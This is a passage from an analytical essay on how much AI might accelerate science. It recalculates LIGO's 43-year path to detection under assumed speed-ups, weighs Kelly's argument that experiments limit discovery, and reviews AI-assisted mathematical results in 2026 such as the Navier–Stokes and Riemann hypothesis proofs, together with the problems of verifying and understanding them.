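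Duraisamy gives no figure for gravitational-wave astronomy, but LIGO's history makes it possible to do better than a single share.

### LIGO's 43 years, recalculated

LIGO's five stages followed one another, so the new total is the sum of the shortened stages:

$$T = \frac{17}{s_1} + \frac{5}{s_2} + \frac{5}{s_3} + \frac{11}{s_4} + \frac{5}{s_5}$$

Each $s$ is the speed-up factor of one stage. Nobody has measured these factors, so the following table uses illustrative values to show which assumptions matter. All figures except those in the last row are in years.

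| Stage | Actual | Research and commissioning take no time | Research 10 times faster, commissioning twice | All stages faster | No first-generation detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and prototypes | 17 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Approval, sites, new leadership | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Construction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Commissioning and first searches | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Installing and tuning Advanced LIGO | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
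| Total | 43 | 15 | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Speed-up factor | 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

Removing the two longest stages cuts 28 years, about two thirds of the total, and still leaves 15. Starting from the 1972 design study, the detection would have come in 1987. In the more modest case, where research goes ten times faster and commissioning twice as fast, it would have come in about 1994, the year construction actually began.

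Even the modest case rests on optimistic assumptions about AI. It makes all 17 research years ten times faster, although physicists spent some of them waiting for grants and some building and testing prototypes by hand. If AI had sped up only half of that stage, the total would be 30 years instead of 22. The commissioning and search stage also combined two kinds of work, tuning the detectors and listening for gravitational waves. The first detectors probably reached their design sensitivity in 2005, and the operators mostly listened for the next five years. If AI had doubled the speed of only the six years of tuning, the total would rise again to about 32 years, which is a speed-up factor of 1.3.

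To cut the total to 10 years, research has to go ten times faster, approval and commissioning five times, and construction and installation twice. The approval speedup is the hardest to believe. AI could have improved the proposal, the cost estimate and perhaps the management, whose failings caused much of the delay. But for approval to go five times faster, the governing board, both chambers of Congress and the states competing for the sites would all have had to finish within a year. If approval took as long as it actually did, the total would be 14 years, with more than a third of that spent on approval.

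In each case, as the long stages shrink, the stages that were originally short come to take up most of the time. Anyone looking for LIGO's bottleneck in 1972 would have pointed to the physics, but if AI could have done the physics in two years, they would have pointed to the federal government instead.

### When the path itself changes

In every column of the table except the last, the stages are the same and only their speed differs. In the last column, LIGO goes straight to its second-generation detector and skips the 11 years of tuning and searching with the first. This leaves 32 years if everything else stays the same.

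LIGO could not have skipped the first generation with everything else unchanged, because the second generation depended on inventions that came between 1998 and 2005. Skipping it would have made sense only if someone had produced these inventions before the buildings were ready.

A very good designer might have had LIGO install the advanced detectors first. If AI had made research ten times faster and delivered those inventions in the same 1.7 years, LIGO could have done this in about 17 years in total. However, the team would have had no practice. The first detectors took four and a half years to go from first lock to design sensitivity, while the advanced detector in Louisiana surpassed them in three months. If an unpracticed team had needed four and a half years for the advanced detectors too, the total would have been about 21 years. Research at the same speed on the old path would have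 taken 28 years in total, so changing the path would have saved another 7 to 11 years, which a speed-up factor for a single stage would not capture.

Steps can also overlap more. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, points out that checking a design while AI is still generating it can shorten the critical path even if the total work stays the same. LIGO's planners had already overlapped construction with instrument design. With faster design work, the engineers might also have replaced the outdated electronics during the five years of approval and reorganization. Barry Barish's team had to do this afterwards.

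Faster thinking can also make research take longer. *Scaling Science* (2026) predicts that as AI produces hypotheses faster, the main bottleneck will move to evaluating them and getting feedback from the physical world. A hypothetical laboratory that spends one month thinking up each design and two months building and testing it needs 18 months for six designs. If AI cuts the thinking to three days per design, six designs take a little under 13 months. But the laboratory now has far more designs than it can build. If it tries nine of them, the work takes about 19 months, though it may produce a better instrument. If instead the AI can tell which three are worth building, the work takes just over six months.

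In that example, the number of tests matters more than the speed of thought. Economists' models don't capture this well because they usually start from a fixed list of tasks. Benjamin Jones notes that new tools may create new tasks for people, which is one reason computers did not replace particle physicists. Duraisamy also warns that the shares in Amdahl's law may shift once AI crosses some threshold. Both effects could be large, and they work in opposite directions.

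### One technology at a time

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to make such estimates more concrete. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how hard particular technologies are to build. It wants some researchers to pick one technology, define it precisely, and state their assumptions about AI (how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, what robots they control). The researchers would then estimate how long these workers would take to build it or what resources they would need, and vary the assumptions to see how the answer changes.

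Epoch AI prefers this to forecasts of economic growth, because total output may be a poor guide to when a particular technology arrives. The weak-link models illustrate the problem, since a world with 19% higher output might have built the next gravitational-wave observatory decades early or not at all.

Epoch AI could think of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI also cites two successes from an older tradition of working out future machines from known physics. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits it picked these cases because they came true.

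Weiss's 1972 study belongs on the same list, and it shows a limit of the method. Like Tsiolkovsky, Weiss established that something was possible and roughly how to do it, but in his case four decades passed before it happened. Calculating how long the work will take is harder than calculating whether it can succeed, and Epoch AI's examples are better evidence that people can calculate whether it can succeed. A proper estimate for LIGO would require counting, for each of the nine sources of noise, how many pieces of hardware people had to build and test before the remedy worked.

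Epoch AI argues that it is possible to estimate the least a superintelligence could do without predicting what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. The argument does not work in reverse, because if expert-level AIs would have needed 20 years for LIGO, smarter ones might still have found a shorter way. The estimate would still show which steps they had to shorten.

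## Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

LIGO's physicists built prototypes and spent years tuning mirrors because they could not predict how all the hardware would behave. A better reasoner might have needed fewer of these tests, and people have argued since at least 2008 about how many fewer.

### Kelly's argument

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked the idea that an AI smarter than people would solve most technical problems soon after it appeared. Kelly called the mistake "thinkism", the belief that one only has to think about a problem well enough to solve it. The argument has three premises:

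- Knowledge of the world needs data, and for many problems nobody has enough. Reading everything biologists have published would not reveal how a cell ages.
- New data come from physical processes. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.
- Many of these processes have fixed speeds. Nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell, and a fast simulation of a cell still has to be checked against a real one.

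If all three are true, discoveries can't be instant. They could still come much sooner than they do now, and Kelly hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, so the dispute is about how large the speedup will be.

The premise about fixed speeds applies to only some of the delays in research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists cell lines that have to grow, mouse colonies that take many months to breed, and disease models that give a first result only once the animals have aged. It also lists ethics approvals, waiting lists for instruments and legal agreements between universities. These can take just as long, but people set their speed and could change it.

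### Fewer and better tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this kind of argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they claim that thinking can replace many tests and speed up the others.

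Sometimes the existing data already contain the answer. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes this idea to an extreme. In a passage that the blogger titotal quotes and sets out to test, a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple thinks of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Yudkowsky claims only that it would consider the theory. It could not do much more, because at the Earth's surface general relativity changes Newton's predictions by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one meter, the difference is less than a nanometer, which no webcam could show.

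*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, points out that half the people in one study recognized Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits. The example therefore shows how little data people need to choose between possibilities they already have in mind. The hot-air balloon is a better example. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials to make one, but the first known one flew in 1783. They lacked the idea, which would have been cheap to test.

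A good reasoner can also choose better tests. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. This is mathematically possible, since ten tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations can narrow 1,024 (2¹⁰) explanations to one. It assumes that the right explanation is among those considered and that somebody can devise tests that split them so evenly.

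There is a little evidence that AI already chooses experiments well. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, while the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's three did. Five drugs are a tiny sample, and Google DeepMind is describing its own product. Still, if the result holds more widely, a laboratory could find more treatments with the same number of tests.

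Another proposal in the supplement is to replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If a laboratory runs it 21 times in parallel and goes with the majority, the chance of a right answer is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{21} \binom{21}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{21-k} \approx 0.97$$

This works only if the errors are independent. If the test fails because cells in a dish behave differently from cells in a body, all 21 runs will tend to give the same wrong result.

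When tests are expensive, people plan more carefully. The supplement compares software engineers, who try things out constantly, with the designers of space probes, who try to get everything right beforehand and fit in as many experiments as they can. Even so, the James Webb telescope went through about ten years of assembly and testing on the ground. Weiss's 1972 study for LIGO was also careful planning, but the engineers still spent years tuning.

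Sometimes a designer can build a working device without running a test first, by preparing for every likely result. The supplement's example is GPS, whose builders designed the satellite clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction. Anyone who wants to know which result is right still has to run the test.

Most of these methods reduce the number of tests that must be done one after another, but they don't shorten the individual tests. If a drug is supposed to keep mice healthy in old age, testing it in a thousand cages at once takes as long as testing it in one. Researchers can shorten the test only if they find an early sign that predicts the outcome, and they have to let some mice grow old to check whether that sign is reliable.

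### Theories ahead of their tests

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that symmetry, simplicity and new mathematics guided many of the deepest advances in physics before anybody tested them. General relativity is the best-known case, and *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein developed it. In 1907 he realized that acceleration mimics gravity, and by 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations but gave them up because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed the theory by two years, and Einstein presented the finished equations on 25 November 1915.

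During those eight years, almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than the theory predicts. So Einstein's main bottleneck was reasoning, and a better mathematician could have saved him two years without any new measurements.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model could have found the mistake of 1913 but is structurally incapable of the leap to new principles. This view may already be too pessimistic. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes AI agents that had to discover the hidden laws of simulated worlds, which were deliberately unlike those on Earth. The leading models improved sharply within six months, although their ability varied a lot between subjects.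 But the agents had to experiment to find the laws, and experiments in a simulation are quick.

Astronomers tested general relativity during the solar eclipse of May 1919 by measuring how much the Sun bends starlight. The supplement says this took eight years and held up no real progress, because the theory had already explained Mercury's orbit. The test came three and a half years after Einstein's final equations. The eight years count from a prediction he published in 1911, which was half the correct value. Anyone who had skipped the test in 1911 because the reasoning looked good would have accepted that wrong value.

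How much Mercury's orbit should count as evidence for general relativity is also disputed. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives less weight to explaining a known result than to predicting a new one. Yudkowsky and Soares call the insistence on new observations a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. They have a point here, since Einstein's equations had no number he could adjust to fit the orbit. But he had also counted Mercury as evidence against his 1913 theory, so the orbit was not a completely independent check on the next one. Checking the theory against the orbit also still required data that astronomers had collected over decades.

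The supplement adds that a civilization with space flight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. This test was not possible in 1915 because the necessary rockets and clocks had not been invented.

Experiments often leave more room for argument than textbooks suggest. In Dwarkesh's *Michael Nielsen*, an April 2026 podcast interview, the quantum-computing researcher Michael Nielsen discusses Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment. Physicists then thought that light was a vibration in a substance called the ether. The Earth's motion through the ether should have produced an "ether wind" that made light travel faster in some directions than in others. Michelson and Morley looked for this difference with an interferometer and found none.

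In the usual story, which Zahavy repeats, the Michelson-Morley experiment destroyed the ether theory, and Einstein solved the resulting crisis in 1905 with special relativity. Nielsen says the experiment ruled out only some of several ether theories. Leading physicists accepted the result and worked on the remaining theories, and Michelson believed in the ether until his death. Einstein later said he was not sure whether he had known of the experiment at the time, and Nielsen thinks it was not decisive for him either way.

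Hendrik Lorentz had already found much of the mathematics of special relativity while keeping the ether. In about 1940, physicists ran a test that was very awkward for his view. They measured how many muons, short-lived particles from the upper atmosphere, survived the trip towards the ground. More survived than would have if time passed at the same rate for all particles, and the difference matched what was expected if time passes more slowly for fast-moving ones. Most physicists had accepted Einstein's version long before this test.

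In a written follow-up, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, gives an older example. Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes around the Sun. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. By then astronomers had accepted the idea for generations, although Copernicus's version of 1543 was neither simpler nor more accurate than the old Earth-centered model. Nielsen's partial explanation is that Newton's theory later accounted for the planets, falling objects and the tides together. Another effect of the Earth's motion on starlight also provided a quicker test. James Bradley discovered it in the 1720s when he looked for the shift and failed to find it.

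Scientists can often choose the right explanation before the decisive measurement, but they can't rely on doing so. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. Astronomers applied the same reasoning to Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Nielsen argues that nobody could have told the two cases apart in advance.

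Better data can make a good idea look worse. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5, and more careful measurements gave 35.46. About a century later, scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37.

| Idea | Proposed | Later evidence | Wait | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
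| Earth orbits the Sun | 3rd century BC | Yearly shift of a star, 1838 | About 2,100 years | Precise enough telescopes |
| Whole-number atomic weights | 1815 | Isotopes, early 20th century | About a century | A way to sort atoms by mass |
| Neptune | 1846 | Sighting, 1846 | Under a year | Nothing |
| Moving clocks run slow | 1905 | Muons, about 1940 | 35 years | Knowledge of muons, and detectors |
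| Gravity bends light (final value) | 1915 | Eclipse, 1919 | 3.5 years | An eclipse |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | LIGO, 2015 | 99 years | A sensitive enough interferometer |

In most of these cases, people waited for an instrument or another discovery, and the measurement itself was fairly quick. The shift of a star takes months to observe, and Advanced LIGO had been running for only days when its first signal arrived. Of the six cases, only the eclipse had a date that nobody could bring forward. The history of physics therefore gives much more support to Kelly's premise that new data need apparatus than to his premise about fixed speeds. This leaves more room for AI to help, because better designers can build apparatus sooner but can't make a mouse age faster without changing what they are studying.

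### What AlphaFold learned from

Kelly quoted a scenario in which an AI works out protein folding within hours as an example of thinkism. Part of that scenario has since come true. Biologists can now often get a useful structure from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, instead of measuring it in a laboratory.

AlphaFold still depended on experiments. It learned from about 180,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades with X-rays and other methods. Measuring them cost several billion dollars, or roughly tens of thousands of dollars per structure. Nielsen calls this mainly a story of data acquisition, in which the AI was a tiny part of the total investment.

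AlphaFold is thus consistent with Kelly's premise about the need for data, but it shows that not every new fact needs its own experiment. Once researchers have measured enough similar things, a model can predict many of the others. Shalyt and colleagues point out, however, that AlphaFold does not provide a clear theory of why proteins fold as they do. LIGO's engineers had no comparable set of measurements to learn from, because nobody had ever operated an interferometer several kilometers long.

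### What LIGO was indispensable for

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between finding a hypothesis, choosing between hypotheses, and measuring a quantity whose value no theory predicts.

AI can already greatly speed up the search for hypotheses. *Conjecture Machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. The AI system Co-Scientist, which had not seen their unpublished result, ranked the same explanation first among five within two days. The comparison is uneven because the team's years also included proving the explanation, which Co-Scientist did not do.

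Choosing between theories is harder to speed up when the data are missing. Physicists have several theories of quantum gravity, which would unite gravity with quantum mechanics, but according to Science 2.0, no experiment favors any of them. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, added another, which he worked out with the model GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. *400 млн токенів GPT-6*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, reports that researchers still have to find out whether it predicts anything measurable that other theories do not. Until they do, physicists have no better way to choose between the theories than before.

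Einstein published the hypothesis of gravitational waves in 1916, decades before LIGO existed. LIGO was not strictly necessary to show that the waves exist, because astronomers had already shown this by measuring the energy loss of a pair of orbiting stars. They still needed observations to do this, but reasoning allowed them to use a radio telescope, which was much cheaper than LIGO.

The rate at which black holes merge is different. Pairs of black holes usually give off no light that a telescope could see, and theories of how stars live and die left the rate wide open. It had to be counted, by LIGO or by another detector at least as sensitive. The estimated rate $R$ is the number of recorded mergers, $N$, divided by the volume and time searched, and its relative uncertainty is

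$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The formula works only for large $N$. After a single event, the true average for the same volume and time could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 4.7 events, a factor of about 90. Reducing the uncertainty to 10% takes about 100 events. Better software could find fainter mergers in the same data, and a better detector would record 100 events sooner, but without any detector there would be no events to count, however good the reasoning.

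## Mathematics and theory, where AI works without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't have to wait for a detector, since nearly all their work is thinking, reading, calculating and writing, and a computer can check the finished argument. If AI can save most of the time in any science, it should be able to do so in mathematics. In 2026, AI helped solve several of the most famous open problems within days or weeks. But in two large trials that also counted failures, more than 97% of the problems remained unsolved.

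### Propose, check, revise

A proof in Lean consists of an exact statement of the theorem and the steps that prove it. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n). If an AI wrote the sum as 2mn instead, Lean would report an error on that line, and the AI could correct it and try again. It can repeat this thousands of times without anyone reading the failed attempts.

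Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that a large program translates the proof into a very simple logical language, and a small one, the kernel, checks every step of the translation. Bugs in the large program therefore can't make a false step valid. The kernel could have bugs too, so programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

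Many people or machines can work on one proof at once. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint", a map of every statement in a proof and how the statements depend on each other. For a theorem about prime numbers, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each took one statement from the map and tried to prove it. The order hardly matters, because a mathematician can use a lemma (an intermediate result) before anybody has proved it, as long as its wording is exact. If the lemma turns out to be false, the work that relied on it may be lost.

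AI agents can divide the work in the same way. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how the startup Axiom translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The agents found their own tasks and worked on them in parallel.

Parallel work also helps in the search for a proof. Suppose a single attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

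$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 100 attempts and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Without Lean to check the proofs, somebody would have to find the ten or so correct ones among the 10,000. In practice, agents that run on the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so the gain is smaller, and extra copies do not help if a problem is beyond the model.

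OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 years. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, they sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars. The proof came in four days largely because the work could be divided and someone was willing to pay to run so many agents at once.

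### The main results of 2026

| Problem | Posed | Years open | Time for the successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 1930s | About 90 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | 35 | Proof found on 18 October, Lean version a day later |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | 1930s | About 90 | Released ten weeks after the result with a force |
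| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | About six weeks |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem would settle it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes the two that allow a force. Smaller teams of agents had started with easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

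Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on a similar approach with AI for almost a year. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began only after hearing about their work, and that it would not say whether it had trained its model on their sessions with its coding tool. OpenAI says that it did not see any of their work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026).

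On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, released a proof that the speed can become infinite without any outside force. Many people would consider this unforced case the more natural question. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

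Local smoothing concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof in October, together with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists generally believed that hypothesis, which puts a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems.

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers but otherwise seem irregular. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked them to the zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals zero. He proposed that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, a smooth formula $\mathrm{li}(x)$ predicts the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, with an error of less than

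$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for all but small $x$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula can miss by at most 1.1 million.

Claude, Anthropic's model, tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, although Anthropic reports that it produced a smaller new result in the process. On 6 October, a model at OpenAI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros to a narrower band around the line but does not place them on it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November after working with Claude for about six weeks. He must therefore have started around the time of OpenAI's announcement.

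Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement for a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. By the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

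### A chosen problem and a typical one

A fair measure of the speed-up compares the date of the proof with the date on which people would have found one without AI. The ratio of 167 years to six weeks, about 1,450, is not a fair measure because Alpöge and Claude started from everything that mathematicians had proved since 1859.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI may have been very close. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it. If the draft is correct, AI brought the solution forward by very little. If it is wrong, AI may have saved decades, since Tao had recently suggested that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050.

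Navier–Stokes also seemed close to being solved. Martin Hairer of EPFL, a Swiss university, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected it to be the next famous problem to be solved. Suppose people would have needed another five years without AI. Measured from when the question was posed, AI cut the time to a proof from 95 years to 90, a factor of less than 1.1. Measured from the start of the successful attempt, it cut the time from five years to 88 hours, a factor of about 500. The larger figure is more useful for guessing how long a new problem will stay unsolved, but it depends entirely on the assumed five years.

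Both successes were also on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize problems, chosen in 2000. People had solved only one of the seven by 2026. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all six unsolved problems, plus a few others. The agents solved Navier–Stokes but none of the other five Millennium problems, although more than half of the tokens went on problems other than Navier–Stokes. A different company's model solved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Two out of six in one autumn is a tiny sample, but it is a far higher rate than one out of seven in 26 years.

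For more ordinary problems, the best record of AI's performance comes from those of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester started collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports on two trials by teams from Google DeepMind. In January 2026, one team tried Google's Gemini model on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, a second team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%.

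The team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If this means per problem tried, each solution cost 39 times as much, or almost $12,000 at $300 per problem. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, and very cheap compared with the millions spent on Navier–Stokes.

Before AI, famous conjectures had an estimated half-life of 117 years, which means that solving 2.5% of them would take about four years. If a better agent came along every four months and solved another 2.5% of the remaining problems, half would be solved in about nine years. This estimate could easily be too pessimistic, because models have improved a great deal since May, or too optimistic, if the first nine problems solved were the easiest.

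AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, although in May it could not solve 344 of the much less famous Erdős problems. The models used in November were newer, and people spent far more effort on the single problem. Famous problems also have many partial results to build on, whereas some Erdős problems have hardly any literature.

### How the successes get counted

VibeMathed, a public catalogue of mathematical results in which AI played an important part, shows very rapid growth:

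| Date | Results listed | New results per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 14 | |
| End of March 2026 | 66 | 17 |
| End of June 2026 | 258 | 64 |
| 9 August 2026 | 510 | About 190 |

Some of this growth may reflect how the results were collected. The website apparently opened only in July 2026, so its compilers had to look up older results afterwards and could easily have missed minor ones from the previous winter. People now submit new results as they appear, which makes the early months look emptier than they were. The catalogue is supposed to be complete from November 2025, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

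Selection is harder to correct for. The catalogue lists only problems that AI solved, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. People also choose problems they think AI can solve, mostly in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). On the catalogue's scale of importance, the Riemann hypothesis gets 100 points and a typical Erdős problem gets 10.

Even the number of successes can be uncertain. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, from a Romanian news site, reports 372 important problems, Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, and Mehta reports 719 manuscripts. The counts may differ partly because some problems led to several manuscripts.

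A problem can also be listed as "open" only because nobody has found the existing solution. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced that he and Liam Price had used a model to solve Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, somebody pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In the January trial, old solutions outnumbered new ones nine to four. Finding old solutions is useful, but it only saves a literature search, which usually takes much less time than a proof.

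### What takes the time now

Translating a proof into Lean used to be a bottleneck. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% certain" that it was correct, so Hales began a computer check in 2003 and finished it in 2014. More recently, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says AI did the job in 11 days. That is about 170 times faster than the five-year plan.

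But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers, which have no negatives. Somebody who forgets this can write a trivial version of a hard conjecture, and Lean will accept the proof. The danger is greatest when the same AI writes both the statement and the proof. VibeMathed therefore keeps a separate category for proofs that pass the computer check but whose statements no independent person has examined.

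This step went quickly for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the library's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one. One checker finished in 28 minutes by running 80 processes in parallel, and the whole verification took a day.

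For less famous problems, someone still has to write the problem statement and check it. Erdős was often vague, and Bloom had to decide which version of a question made the most sense. The Google DeepMind team tried only 353 problems in May because it limited itself to those that people had already written in formal logic.

Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann hypothesis proof does not even have a conventional paper. Newspapers reported a draft of 250,000 pages, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the figure was a joke, for which Alpöge later apologized. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

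The delay matters for later research, as the unit distance problem shows. In 1946, Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians commented on it in a companion paper that also contained a simpler version of the proof. Within days, others used related techniques to solve further problems, and within weeks people had substantially improved the original result. Until somebody rewrites the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians can't build on it as quickly.

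OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize groups to work out what the manuscripts mean. This is sensible, but it relies on a small number of specialists, and the models produce manuscripts much faster than specialists can read them. Bloom complains about amateurs who post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

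Formal recognition takes even longer. According to Techno-Science, the Clay institute considers a prize only after the work has been published, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Even if Alpöge's code counted as a publication on the day he released it, his six weeks would be only about 5% of the shortest possible time from the start of the work to a prize.

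People also still choose most of the questions. Someone at OpenAI decided to try the Millennium problems, and Alpöge decided to start from Stepanov's proof. AI systems can suggest questions too, but a computer can't check whether a question was worth asking the way it can check whether an answer is right. The October release made this more pressing, because hundreds of answers arrived before anybody had decided which deserved attention first.

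### What mathematicians think of it

Tim Gowers, who holds posts at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance proof without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

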